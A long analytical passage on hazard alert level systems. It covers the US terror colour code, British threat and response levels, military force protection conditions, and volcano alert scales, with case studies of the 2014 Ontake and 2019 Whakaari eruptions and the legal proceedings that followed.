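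When no attack follows a terrorism alert, the reason may be that the alert worked. People who hear a hurricane warning can see whether the storm arrives, but the public may see nothing when a terrorist attack is prevented. None of the orange alerts up to mid-2007 ended because police had broken up a terrorist cell. Only the August 2004 alert was publicly linked to later arrests, in London, and there is no evidence that the alert led to them.

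The measures attached to each level also affected the estimate of danger. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could raise the level when the war began and still avoid red. An anonymous official explained that going to red would mean closing public facilities and might cause panic. With a separate posture scale, the administration could have kept its estimate unchanged and still chosen which buildings to close.

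The Department of Homeland Security tried to restore confidence in September 2003 by promising to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. In July 2005, after the London bombings, it raised the level for transport to orange even though its secretary, Michael Chertoff, said he had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. The department lowered the level a month later, citing the lack of specific threats. The change to orange makes sense as a precautionary increase in readiness, but the department could not use the scale to announce one without also saying that the risk was high.

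By August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought alerts might be political. President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of three points after the level went up, which gave his administration a motive to raise it but does not prove that anybody acted on that motive. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later said some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level when his department saw no good reason to. The lowering of the level in February 2003 is stronger evidence that factors other than the threat affected the colour.

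Shapiro and Cohen proposed that each colour should call only for cheap measures that would be useful in almost any emergency, such as updating telephone lists. The government would order more expensive measures separately, for specific regions. It would agree beforehand with states and companies on sets of these measures and the intelligence that would justify each set, with stronger evidence required for more disruptive measures. A company asked to double its guards could then infer how serious the intelligence was without seeing it. This would be a partial mapping rule, because it would link evidence to actions without requiring every user to take every action.

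### The 2011 replacement

In 2009 a 17-member task force reviewed the colour code. Its chairs were Fran Townsend, a former homeland security adviser to Bush, and William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*, its members disagreed about whether to abolish the colours but agreed that if the system was kept, it would need reform to win back public confidence. They recommended cutting the levels from five to three, as Government Technology's *Revising the Homeland Security Color Coded Warning System* reported. They also wanted to make blue the normal level, which would have ended the permanent "elevated" risk level.

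The security writer Schneier (2009) objected in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* that an alert is ineffective if it causes dread without giving people anything to do. Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, said that the colours had "faded in utility", according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). In April 2011 she replaced them with the National Terrorism Advisory System.

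The new system had two levels of alert, "elevated" and "imminent", and no level applied between alerts. An alert would describe the threat, as far as secrecy allowed, and recommend actions. It would expire on a stated date unless the department extended it, whereas a level under the colour code had stayed in force until officials decided to lower it.

*The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) noted that by May 2015 the department had not issued any alerts under the new system. The threshold may have been too high, or no threat may have needed a public alert in those four years. In December 2015 the department added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, for general trends that did not justify an alert. The expiry dates removed the bias towards leaving alerts in force, but officials still had to judge when a threat was worth announcing.

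### Threat and response levels in Britain

From 1970 the Ministry of Defence used a scale called BIKINI to tell staff at military and government sites how alert to be. Its states were white, black, black special, amber and red. Each state was defined by the threat, from a stable situation at white to information about an attack on a particular target at red, but also called for security precautions. BIKINI was therefore another fused scale, though for trained staff rather than the public.

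Intelligence analysts set separate threat levels, which were secret. British officials told GAO in 2004 that publishing these levels could expose sources and lead terrorists to change their plans. The officials also saw little point in worrying people who could usually do nothing about a threat.

On 26 May 2005 JTAC, the centre that assesses terrorist threats to Britain, lowered the national level from "severe general" to "substantial" because its analysts knew of no group with both the intention and the ability to attack the country. Six weeks later, on 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network. The analysts had treated the absence of a known group as evidence that the danger had fallen, although they might have missed one.

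Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, reported on the attacks in May 2006. It judged that lowering the threat level had been reasonable given the intelligence at the time and was unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the attacks. But the committee doubted the value of a system in which the level could change with little practical effect, and it asked for more openness about threat and alert levels.

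Two months later the government announced the scheme that Britain still uses, and from 1 August 2006 it published the national threat level. The table below combines the government's 2006 definitions with the current ones.

| Threat level | An attack is... (2006) | An attack is... (now) | Related response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | unlikely | highly unlikely | Normal: routine security |
| Moderate | possible, but not likely | possible, but not likely | Normal |
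| Substantial | a strong possibility | likely | Heightened: additional measures that sites can sustain |
| Severe | highly likely | highly likely | Heightened |
| Critical | expected imminently | highly likely in the near future | Exceptional: maximum security |

Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the threat levels and security practitioners set the response levels, though MI5 originally assessed domestic terrorism separately. ProtectUK, the police advice service, lets each public venue decide what measures to take at each response level. When John Reid, then home secretary, introduced the scheme, he wrote that threat levels "in themselves do not require specific responses from the public".

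The government publishes the threat level but keeps response levels private. ProtectUK advises venues to display their response level where staff can see it but the public cannot, so that terrorists cannot learn what defences to expect. Cold War commanders sometimes wanted an adversary to notice their readiness, but a shopping centre has more reason to hide the details of its security.

The British threat level has not fallen easily, even with separate scales. Since 2006 it has mostly been at severe and has never gone below substantial, according to Sky News' *How the UK's terror threat levels work* (2026). It has reached critical four times, in August 2006, June 2007, May 2017 and September 2017. The last critical period ended within days, but the level then stayed at severe until November 2019.

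This record does not show whether analysts were reluctant to lower the level or the threat really was that persistent. The definitions have no fixed time period, so nobody can check whether "likely" was accurate by counting the attacks that followed. Either way, a long stay at severe is a problem for the people using the level, because the "additional" measures become routine if the response is heightened for almost twenty years.

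Event organisers can also ignore the level. When a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, the national level was severe, as it had been since August 2014. The public inquiry found that those in charge of the event did not seem to have considered the threat in their planning, according to ProtectUK's *Purple Guide Chapter on Counter Terrorism*. The chapter now tells organisers they must consider the threat level when deciding what security an event needs.

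The British system leaves the response to the people who know each site, so it depends on someone there making a decision. The organisers in Manchester had good reason to read "severe" as a continuing condition, since the level had not changed for almost three years, but a continuing danger still needs a plan. Making someone responsible for the response helps only if they also have a duty to review it.

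The rise to severe on 30 April 2026 was the first since November 2021. The related response level stayed at heightened, but the rise gave site managers a reason to check whether their measures were still enough.

### Force protection in the US military

The colour code did not apply to American military bases because the armed forces already had two scales. One has four terrorism threat levels (low, moderate, significant and high) that describe the danger in a particular country. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the regional military commands assess this danger from what they know of terrorist groups' abilities, intentions and activity, and of how easily the groups can operate there.

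The other scale determines how units protect themselves. It has five force protection conditions, called normal, alpha, bravo, charlie and delta, each with a minimum set of measures that every unit must take. The head of each large command, such as Central Command in the Middle East, sets a condition for the whole area, and the commander of a base can add measures to the minimum.

When the national colour code went to orange, the Pentagon reviewed the intelligence that had prompted the rise, and military commanders then decided whether to change their own condition. GAO noted that this let base commanders set measures according to local threats.

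Military doctrine also gives reasons for keeping the two scales separate. A terrorism threat level does not predict when an attack will come, so a change in level does not warn of a particular attack. A commander choosing a protection condition must also consider how easily attackers could get into a base, how important the base is, and whether its forces could still do their job after an attack. Two bases in the same country may need different conditions even if their commanders agree about the terrorist threat.

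The force protection conditions were once called THREATCONs, short for threat conditions. The Pentagon renamed them in 2001 to avoid confusion with threat levels. The confusion persisted, since GAO still told Congress in its 2004 review that the system "rates threats".

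## Volcano alert levels and the dispute over who decides, 2006 to 2018

### Three national scales

New Zealand's volcano scale uses threat-estimate levels, while most of Japan's levels are instructions to the public. For example, level 3 in New Zealand means a minor eruption is under way, but in Japan it means people should stay off the volcano, whether or not it has erupted. The United States has one scale for people on the ground and another for aircraft. The table lists each country's levels in rising order, so levels in the same row are not equivalent. "Unrest" means signs such as earthquakes, swelling ground or escaping gas without an eruption.

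| United States, 2006 (ground level / aviation colour) | New Zealand, 2014 | Japan, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal / green: usual background activity | 0: no unrest | 1: normal |
| Advisory / yellow: unrest above the background | 1: minor unrest | 2: do not approach the crater |
| Watch / orange: heightened unrest, or an eruption that poses little danger | 2: moderate to heightened unrest | 3: do not approach the volcano |
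| Warning / red: a dangerous eruption is imminent or under way | 3: minor eruption | 4: prepare to evacuate |
| | 4: moderate eruption | 5: evacuate |
| | 5: major eruption | |

The American colours came from a near-disaster in December 1989, when a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines during an eruption of Redoubt, in Alaska. The crew restarted them only 1 km above the nearby peaks. Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, recount how the head of the Alaska observatory then proposed a four-colour code for airlines. At a staff meeting, his colleagues, including specialists in ash, earthquakes and mudflows, expanded it into a six-by-six matrix. The observatory went back to four colours after the meeting, and the International Civil Aviation Organization later adopted them worldwide.

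In 2006 the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the country's volcano observatories, replaced their separate local schemes with a national standard. It kept the colour codes for aircraft and introduced alert levels in words for people on the ground. A lava flow that threatens houses but puts little ash into the air can therefore rate a "warning" on the ground and only orange for pilots. Both scales describe the hazard and neither specifies a response, so they do not pair a threat level with a readiness level.

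The words for the volcano alert levels came from weather forecasting. Fearnley (2011) reports in *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* that emergency managers had asked for these words, and that they disliked colours partly because the homeland security colour code had devalued them. But the National Weather Service ranks an "advisory" above a "watch" for a windstorm, while the volcano system ranks it below. Most of the scientists Fearnley interviewed found the order hard to remember.

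The third American level, orange, also covers both a volcano that may be about to erupt and one that is erupting harmlessly. A pilot flying from Alaska to Hawaii once saw that Kilauea was at orange and, based on his experience at home, expected ash and a diversion. He landed without trouble and later learned that the volcano had been erupting all along, with only a small plume.

Japan's levels depend on who lives near the volcano as well as on what the volcano is doing. The Japan Meteorological Agency uses them to mark out dangerous areas and the extent of any evacuation, and it also outlines the activity it expects, which makes the scale fused. The same earthquakes might justify level 5 beside a town and level 2 on an uninhabited island, so readers can't tell from the levels which of two volcanoes is more active. New Zealand's levels allow that comparison but don't show how many people are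 at risk.

### Revising the New Zealand scale

New Zealand adopted its first official scale in 1994 and a second in September 1995, a week before Mount Ruapehu began a long eruption. The second scale defined its levels one way for frequently active volcanoes and another way for reawakening ones, so two volcanoes at the same level could be behaving differently.

A doctoral researcher spent three years from August 2010 among the volcanologists at GNS Science, the institute that sets the alert level, and watched them vote on it. The researcher also interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of the alert levels, including emergency managers and people from aviation and insurance, and read bulletins, emails and contingency plans. Three volcanoes became restless in 2012 and two of them erupted, so the researcher could observe real decisions.

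The old scale had no level to show that a frequently active volcano was becoming more dangerous, which was when users most needed guidance. These volcanoes spent long periods at level 1, and the next level meant an eruption. "There's nowhere to go until it erupts," one scientist complained. GNS could describe a growing danger in the bulletins it issued with each level, but some users did not read a bulletin if the level had not changed. Emergency managers might therefore have missed a warning of an imminent eruption.

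Scientists' votes also depended on how they expected users to respond, even though the scale defined its levels by volcanic activity. When a volcano's activity was close to the boundary between two levels, some scientists waited for firmer evidence because they thought users would overreact to a rise. Others voted for the higher level as a precaution, to prompt a response.

Participants then considered five possible foundations for a new scale. A scale's foundation is the quantity that separates one level from the next. The existing scale used volcanic activity, which scientists could judge quickly and with little interpretation, though some users found it hard to turn into decisions. One scientist suggested using the position of the magma, the molten rock underground. Critics replied that this would imply scientists always knew where the magma was. A user pointed out that finding out might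 have taken months after the 2012 eruption at Tongariro.

A hazard foundation would grade the chance that something dangerous, such as falling rock, would reach a particular place. A risk foundation would grade the chance of harm to society, so the same eruption could score high in Auckland, where 1.4 million people live on a volcanic field, and low on uninhabited Macauley Island. The fifth option based levels on activity during unrest and on the size of the danger area once an eruption began. The study ruled out levels based on emergency actions, because scientists set the level in New Zealand and civil defence agencies decide the response.

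The researcher sent the findings to 47 people, and 17 of them ranked the five options. The nine scientists clearly preferred activity. The eight users leaned slightly towards the mixture, but that could have reversed if one or two of them had changed their minds. Participants liked risk least, apparently because calculating it involved so much uncertainty and they had little experience of a scale based on it. One emergency manager wanted activity and hazard together, arguing that people resent instructions given without reasons.

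The scale that took effect on 1 July 2014 was still based on volcanic activity, and it listed the likely hazards beside each level. It used the same definitions for every volcano and filled a gap in the old scale by adding a second level of unrest below eruption. GNS coloured the scale purple so that people would not confuse it with the aviation code or with hazard maps.

Users and most of the scientists had also wanted the scale to include forecasts, but GNS left forecasts to the bulletins. A useful forecast needs a time period and a size, and no single wording would have suited every volcano in the country. Some scientists also feared losing credibility if they forecast an eruption that did not happen. The decision made the level easier to set, but it kept the most useful information in the bulletins, which some users skipped.

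The scale measures only volcanic activity, and geological evidence suggests that Auckland's volcanoes are very unlikely to produce an eruption large enough for level 5. A level 3 or 4 eruption there could still do far more harm than a level 5 eruption on a remote island.

Most contingency plans that referred to the old scale tied only general steps to its levels, such as seeking scientific advice. Aviation was an exception, because the size of the restricted airspace around a New Zealand volcano depended on the ground alert level, not on the aviation colour code. When GNS scientists voted on the state of a volcano, they were therefore also deciding where aircraft could fly.

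### How American observatories chose a level

Official USGS policy is that volcanologists should base their evaluations on science and leave social questions to the civil authorities. Fearnley examined what happened in practice at the agency's five observatories, in Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii, Long Valley in California, and Yellowstone. She observed meetings and, between 2007 and 2009, conducted 93 interviews with scientists and with users such as emergency managers, park managers, aviation officials and journalists.

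A decision usually began when computers monitoring the instruments alerted a duty scientist to, for example, an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more. Staff then discussed what the volcano was doing, often with incomplete data, and drew on their familiarity with that volcano. The scientist in charge changed the level, usually after the staff reached a consensus. The observatory telephoned the most important agencies in a set order to explain the change, then sent a written notice to everyone else.

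Fearnley found that wider social and environmental risks played "a key role" when scientists changed a volcano's alert level. Scientists were also under legal pressure, because a change of level counted as a formal warning under federal disaster law. Many users said that this discouraged observatories from changing a level until they were more certain. One senior scientist in Hawaii said that the system forced scientists to think about the alert levels rather than the science.

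Users often wanted less caution than this and preferred an early, uncertain warning to silence. A Forest Service official in the Cascades recalled that in 2004 people debated the wording of a short statement when they should have been telephoning to say that something had changed. Users also treated the level as a measure of how urgently they should pay attention, whereas scientists meant it as a short description of the volcano. Emergency managers thus read the observatory's threat estimate as something like a posture level.

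The national scale suited some volcanoes badly. At Long Valley the level had never changed, and Kilauea erupted so continuously that it stayed at watch and orange. People in Hawaii could come to see that level as normal, as Americans had with the yellow terrorism level. The observatory there set up a separate scale for sulphur dioxide, a volcanic gas that affected residents regardless of the alert level.

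The interviews are good evidence that scientists discussed the consequences of a level when setting it, and the New Zealand researcher found the same by watching scientists vote. Interviews cannot show how often, or by how much, levels would have differed if scientists had ignored the consequences. The written definitions in both countries carefully described only the volcano, but this did not keep expected responses out of the estimate.

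### Papale's case against alert levels

In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (2017), Papale argued that scientists could not avoid this problem as long as they issued levels. A volcano changes continuously, and nothing underground corresponds to the step from one level to the next. He thinks the steps are useful only because people act on them, and that it would be unreasonable for an official to take disruptive action unrelated to a change in level. A scientist who raises the level therefore triggers action, even if the scale does not mention any.

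Those actions may include closing tourist sites, shutting down blast furnaces or evacuating a city. Volcanologists usually lack both the knowledge of economics, transport and politics needed to weigh them and a public mandate to do so. The definitions also leave volcanologists wide discretion, because words such as "slight", "elevated" and "intense" do not specify when the level should change. A scientist deciding whether an earthquake swarm is "intense" knows the disruption a higher level would cause, and may unknowingly let that affect the decision.

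Papale concludes that scientists should stop using levels and publish probabilities, along with the uncertainty in them. One way to calculate these is an event tree, which breaks an eruption into stages and estimates the chance of each stage given the one before:

P(eruption) = P(unrest) × P(magma is moving | unrest) × P(eruption | magma is moving).

Scientists can start from the record of past eruptions and revise each term as new measurements arrive. They tried this in a February 2014 exercise about Campi Flegrei, a volcano on the edge of Naples. One group invented the measurements, and the other scientists had to respond without knowing what would happen next. The volcano was already showing unrest, so the first term was 100%. If the scientists had put the second at 60% and the third at 10%, the chance of an eruption in the coming week would have been 6%.

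Officials would then decide what to do at 6%. Papale recommends the cost-loss rule as a starting point, with political and social considerations added, and he does not object to officials calling the resulting thresholds "alert levels". In effect, scientists would be responsible for the probability, and officials for the posture scale and the rule that maps one to the other.

The threshold for an evacuation must allow for the time people need to leave. Papale cites a reconstruction of the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius in which including such delays lowered the threshold probability by 13%. With the lower threshold, officials would have ordered the evacuation six days earlier. In a real crisis nobody would know the eruption date, so the best time to leave would be much less certain.

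He makes an exception where precautions cost little. Diverting a flight around possible ash costs an airline very little compared with losing an aircraft, so even a tiny probability justifies the diversion and a simple colour code is good enough. The same applies to a volcano with few people nearby. He is mainly concerned with places like Naples, Auckland and Seattle, where both a false alarm and a missed eruption would do great damage.

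The evidence from the United States and New Zealand supports much of this argument. Scientists considered responses when they set levels, and New Zealand's airspace restrictions followed directly from a scientific vote. But Papale goes too far in claiming that levels have no value apart from the actions they trigger. He says elsewhere in the article that they allow a quick comparison of many volcanoes. The Washington centre that warns pilots about ash monitors up to 500 volcanoes and uses the colours to decide which ones to watch, although Fearnley found that it does not put the colours in its messages.

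Using probabilities also seems unlikely to free scientists from the pressure. Estimating the probabilities in an event tree takes judgement, and a scientist who fears an unnecessary evacuation could choose 5% over 8% just as easily as "watch" over "warning". But probabilities can be checked against outcomes in a way that a phrase like "heightened unrest" can't. If eruptions follow only one in fifty of the forecasts that gave a 10% chance, the forecasters were exaggerating.

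Italy had already formally separated the roles by having its civil protection department, not its volcanologists, change the alert level. But the department usually takes advice from a commission of scientists, and Papale acknowledges that its members are likely to weigh social risks too. The commission became notorious when scientists went on trial over their advice before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Since Italian scientists still face the problem of weighing social risks when someone else sets the level, the cause must lie partly in the advice officials ask for, and switching from levels to probabilities would not change that.

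### Replies to Papale

Fearnley and Beaven share Papale's concern about the position levels put scientists in, and agree that scientists should not decide non-scientific questions. But they do not think scientists can stick to science once they are advising officials in a crisis. An emergency manager who hears that a volcano is restless will ask whether to evacuate, and a useful answer depends on knowing what the manager can do. Users in both countries relied more on conversations than on levels. "I'd make a phone call," one New Zealander said when asked about a local eruption.

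Fearnley and Beaven base their argument on earlier research into how science reaches policymakers, including a review of more than 30 cases. The review found that officials use scientific information when it is credible, it is relevant to their decisions, and they see the process behind it as legitimate. A carefully calculated probability may be credible but not relevant to officials' decisions. Fearnley and Beaven want scientists and officials to work out response plans together before a crisis, so that each side knows what the other will mean by an alert level. Several American observatories already did this.

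Fearnley and Beaven also suggest replacing alert levels with an "awareness" scale that would show how urgently users should pay attention. Scientists could raise it early, while still unsure what the volcano would do. Like WATCHCON, the Korean surveillance scale, it would call for a response that uses few resources and improves the next decision. They offer the scale as a sketch and report no trial of it.

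One could also reply that few officials could use a bare probability. An official who hears "6%" also needs to know the period it covers, how uncertain it is and what an evacuation would cost. Papale accepts that officials need much more than numbers and graphs, and that most observatories have no expert in statistics. Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether to evacuate a hypothetical town on the basis of an eruption forecast, and found that they chose to evacuate less often when the forecast gave the probability in words. The experiment does not show which form led to better decisions, so it is not evidence that officials are better off without numbers. It does show that the form of a forecast affects what people do with it, which is a reason to train officials and test the wording in advance.

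Indonesia is an objection to Papale's case, which assumes that society has not asked scientists to decide. Indonesian volcanologists increasingly have a duty to recommend actions, including evacuation, which Papale recognises as an exception. In such a country, considering the consequences is part of a scientist's job.

The resulting levels are harder to read as estimates, however. In 2013 Indonesia's volcano agency kept the alert for Sinabung below the highest level even while the volcano sent ash 7 to 10 km into the air, because there was little danger to people on the ground. The agency waited to raise it until the lava dome at the summit was likely to collapse, so that evacuations would be in proportion to the risk. This was a sensible way to set readiness, but a foreign volcanologist who took the level as a description of the eruption would have thought Sinabung was quieter than it was.

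The two sides disagree more about how to protect the estimate than about who should decide. Papale is right that a judgement about a volcano should not change because an evacuation is expensive. Fearnley and Beaven do not show that it should, but they are right that officials need advice as well as a number. A scientist can provide both by first giving the chance of an eruption and then separately discussing what the official might do. A single alert level cannot keep the estimate and the advice separate, so scientists tend to work the advice into the estimate.

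### How levels performed before eruptions

In *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) checked how often observatories had raised the alert level before a volcano erupted. They began with 291 eruptions in 17 countries and discarded those with incomplete records, which left 194 eruptions of 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They excluded Italy and Iceland because the alert levels there were either unpublished or unobtainable.

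The team plotted each volcano's alert level from 30 days before the eruption until its end, and sorted the eruptions into five categories.

| Category | What happened to the level | Eruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not rise before or during the eruption | 75 (39%) |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption had begun | 76 (39%) |
| Premature | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 (3%) |
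| Almost | It rose before the eruption, but not to a high alert | 28 (14%) |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 (5%) |

Winson and colleagues counted the last two categories as appropriate, which gave a success rate of 19%. The rate was about 30% for eruptions that scored at least 3 on the standard index of explosive size. Larger eruptions tend to have longer and stronger warning signs, while a small burst of steam and ash may have no detectable ones. Alert levels were also appropriate more often at volcanoes with closed vents, where rising magma has to break rock and so causes more earthquakes.

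Having more instruments also seemed to help. Observatories issued appropriate alert levels for 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with only one or two seismometers close by, and for 43% at volcanoes with three or four along with other equipment. But the team used the most recent information about each network, so for eruptions in the 1990s it may have counted instruments that observatories installed later.

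The study then added a sixth category, for rises in the alert level with no eruption in the next 30 days. It argued that these rises were appropriate because the volcanoes had been restless. Including them raised the success rate to 55%, but this figure is a share of alerts, while the earlier one was a share of eruptions, so it leaves out the 75 missed eruptions. Judging by the proportions in the study, counting those would lower it to about 38%.

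The scoring also makes false alarms hard to find. A rise with no eruption counted as appropriate, and a rise counted as premature only if the observatory lowered the level and the volcano then erupted within the 30-day window. The paper compared the five premature alerts with the far larger number of missed and late ones and advised observatories to raise levels more freely. That advice may be right, but an observatory that raised the level at every sign of unrest would have scored very well. The paper also had no way to count episodes of unrest that led to neither an alert nor an eruption.

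Papale cites Winson and colleagues' advice to raise levels freely in support of his claim that a change of level triggers action. The advice would be odd for a pure estimate, which should be as accurate as possible and not lean high or low. It can make sense for a readiness level, because closing footpaths for a week does much less harm than an eruption among hikers, and Winson and colleagues were in effect recommending action as a precaution.

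They also found signs that scientists already considered the population at risk. In one country with many people living near volcanoes, observatories issued appropriate alert levels for about 21% of eruptions where fewer than a million people lived within 30 km, and 45% where more did. But the relationship was not significant across all 11 countries. Observatories may also install better instruments near cities, which would produce the same pattern even if scientists didn't consider population when setting alert levels.

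More seriously, the test treats every alert level as a forecast. The New Zealand levels in the sample described current activity and did not necessarily predict anything, so an eruption that began at level 1 could count as missed even though GNS had applied its definitions correctly. In Japan, a volcano with nobody near it might erupt without any need for more protective measures. The 19% is therefore a poor measure of how well scientists understood the volcanoes or how well officials protected people. It does show that someone who waited for the level to rise before leaving a volcano would usually have waited too long. The sample ends in 2013, so it excludes the eruptions of Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019, which killed visitors while the alert levels were low.

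## Two fatal eruptions under low alert levels, 2014 and 2019

At 11:52 on 27 September 2014, Mount Ontake in central Japan erupted while its alert was at the lowest of five levels. It was a fine Saturday in the season of autumn leaves, and many hikers were near the summit. The eruption killed 58 people and left five missing, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths*. On 9 December 2019, Whakaari, a volcanic island off New Zealand also known as White Island, erupted while tourists were walking on it, killing 22 people. Its alert was at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5.

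Japan's alert scale gives instructions, while New Zealand's gives descriptions. Eruptions killed people in both countries, but the victims had come to be near the crater in different ways.

### Why Ontake stayed at level 1

Instruments on Ontake recorded 52 volcanic earthquakes on 10 September 2014 and 85 the next day. The Japan Meteorological Agency's written criteria for raising the volcano to level 2, at which hikers must keep away from the crater, included 50 or more earthquakes in a day. But the criteria were a guide, according to a note beside them, and staff were to judge from all the data. The staff used that discretion and kept the volcano at level 1.

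Their reasons appear in the Tokyo High Court's judgment in a later lawsuit, published by Courts of Japan. Ontake's previous eruption, in 2007, came about two months after earthquakes peaked at 164 in one day. In 1988 and 1992, no eruption followed days with 50 or more earthquakes. Volcanic tremor, a continuous shaking, had preceded the eruptions of 1991 and 2007 by weeks, but in 2014 none appeared until the day of the eruption. Five low-frequency earthquakes, which have the same mechanism as tremor, occurred between 14 and 24 September. On 17 September the staff emailed outside professors that they did not plan to raise the level unless something else changed. Nobody objected, though one professor later testified to having felt uneasy about the message but lacking the knowledge to argue against it.

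On 25 September a participant in the agency's weekly review pointed out that satellite positioning stations seemed to be moving away from the summit, as they would if the mountain were swelling. Two stations had moved 7 mm, but one of them had moved 6 mm over the same weeks of the previous year. The station nearest the summit had moved only 2 mm, and not outwards. The participants concluded that they could not distinguish the movement from noise. Japan's mapping authority reviewed the data after the eruption and could not distinguish it either.

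These are sensible reasons for doubting that an eruption was coming, but weaker reasons for letting hikers walk up to the crater. The staff knew of three earlier periods with at least 50 earthquakes in a day, and an eruption had followed one of them. Three cases are far too few to give a probability, but the cost-loss rule does not need a precise one here. If closing the summit for a few weeks does a hundredth as much harm as a deadly eruption would, closing it is justified at any probability above 1%.

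However, false alarms also do harm, and that belongs in the calculation. Discover's *Victims' Families Sue Japan for Failing to Warn of Eruption* argued that the agency had not really misread its data, and that people may refuse to leave in a real crisis if too many false alarms have damaged volcanologists' credibility. The harm would be greater from needlessly evacuating a town than from needlessly roping off a crater.

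### What "normal" meant to a hiker

The agency's leaflet on Ontake explains that each level has a keyword so that residents, tourists and climbers can see at a glance what to do. In 2014 the keyword for level 1 was "normal". This gave hikers no instruction, and they could easily have concluded from it that the crater was safe.

The definition of level 1 did not go that far. A hazard map from Semboku City, for a different volcano, has a table that describes the state of the volcano at each level in one column and what climbers should do in another. At level 1 the volcano is calm, but it may emit ash inside the crater that would endanger the lives of people there. The authorities may close the crater if necessary, but the column for climbers lists "nothing in particular", so someone who read only that column would not learn about the danger from ash.

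On 18 May 2015 the agency replaced "normal" with "be mindful that this is an active volcano". It said it made the change so that people would properly understand that the mountain was an active volcano. So the agency thought the old word could mislead, but this does not establish how many of the hikers had checked the level, or would have stayed at home if the keyword had been different.

Some of the false confidence may have come from having a warning system at all. A 2016 article on the disaster-prevention site n-bouka.or.jp noted that many people had come to take eruption forecasts for granted since the agency began issuing volcanic warnings in 2007, even though forecasting was still at the research stage. People who believe that a warning always comes before an eruption will be reassured when there is none, whatever keyword the alert level carries.

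Ontake was at level 1 again in August 2026. In that month's bulletin, the agency warned climbers that ash could burst suddenly from one of the craters and told them to obey local closures and bring a helmet. Level 1 now came with instructions, which the label "normal" had not provided.

### What the Japanese courts decided

In January 2017 the families of five victims sued, arguing that the agency should have raised the level to 2, which would have closed the crater area (The Japan Times, 2017). The case grew to 32 plaintiffs, who claimed 376 million yen from the national government and Nagano prefecture. In July 2022 the trial court found that agency officials had breached their duty of care, but it dismissed the claim because it did not find that the breach had caused the deaths and injuries.

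The Tokyo High Court dismissed the appeal on 21 October 2024 and also overturned the finding of a breach. Under its test, which Japan's Ministry of Justice has summarised, a decision to keep the level at 1 is unlawful only if it was so markedly unreasonable, given the volcanology of the time, that it exceeded the officials' discretion. The judges accepted that raising the level after the meeting of 25 September would have been quite conceivable, but held that keeping it at 1 was within the permissible range. The families' defeat became final in the Supreme Court in January 2026, Jiji Press reported.

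The families had argued that officials should have raised the level as a precaution, since they could not rule out that the mountain was swelling. The High Court replied that a rise to level 2 is legally a warning, and that a warning must be based on observations that lead officials to expect something that could cause a serious disaster. Being unable to rule out swelling did not meet that standard. The ruling does not forbid the agency to act as a precaution, but it means the agency had no duty to do so in 2014.

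The families also pointed out that the climbing season had not ended. The court answered that the warnings exist to protect whoever is near the crater, so the number of people there would hardly affect the decision, which should depend mainly on how likely an eruption is. That reasoning suits a threat-estimate level, but a decision to close a summit should also consider the number of hikers, because it determines how much harm an eruption would do. Japanese hikers were therefore receiving the level as an instruction, while the court judged the officials who set it mainly on their forecast.

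After the eruption, the agency deleted the note that had made the criteria only a guide. According to the families, any one of the listed signs must now lead to level 2. If so, the rule for mapping signs to levels has changed from discretionary to automatic. The new rule would have closed the crater area after the earthquakes of 10 September 2014, but also in 1988 and 1992, when no eruption followed. The court refused to apply the stricter rule to 2014 because the agency had adopted it as a result of what it learned from the eruption.

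Nagano prefecture had left a seismometer on the summit broken. The High Court held that the prefecture owed hikers no legal duty to maintain it. An automatic rule needs working instruments more than a discretionary one does, because no official is there to notice that the earthquake count looks too low.

### Landing on Whakaari at level 2

New Zealand's GNS Science raised Whakaari's alert level from 1 to 2 (moderate to heightened unrest) on 18 November 2019. Three weeks later, at 2:11 pm on 9 December, the volcano erupted with 47 tourists and guides on the island. Twenty-two of them died. The 25 survivors were all injured, according to the Rotorua Daily Post.

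Tours continued after the alert level rose. Scoop's *Charter Company Sentenced Over Whakaari/White Island Failings* records that Inflite Charters had run trips earlier on the day of the eruption but had no customers on the island when it erupted. White Island Tours had told the public that it operated through the varying alert levels, with a safety plan for each, and that an eruption could happen at any level.

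That statement was accurate about the volcano, and whoever wrote it cannot have thought that level 2 meant safe. The problem arises when an operator uses the level to decide whether to land. On the New Zealand scale, level 3 is a minor eruption, so level 2 is the highest level a volcano can reach without erupting. An operator whose rule is to land at level 2 and stop at level 3 will therefore not cancel any tours under that rule before the first eruption. An operator can base a sensible landing rule on a descriptive scale, but has to choose the cut-off by considering what an eruption would do to people on the island, which the definitions of the levels leave out.

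The evidence that operators treated the level as permission comes mostly from what they did. They landed on the island at level 2, so the level did not deter them, but we cannot tell from this whether a manager thought "the scientists have not closed it" or had weighed the danger separately and accepted it. GNS could not have closed the island by raising the level.

Level 2 remains easy to misread. After a small eruption in August 2025, GNS again described Whakaari as showing moderate to heightened unrest and kept it at level 2. The Bay of Plenty Times explained that the level mostly referred to the hazards of unrest, but that an eruption was still possible.

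### The New Zealand prosecutions and inquest

WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, investigated the eruption in the largest inquiry in its history. Inflite pleaded guilty to health and safety failings, although none of its customers had been hurt. WorkSafe's chief executive said that Inflite's workers or customers could very easily have been the ones who died. The company had a duty to manage the risk beforehand, and lucky timing did not excuse its failure to do so.

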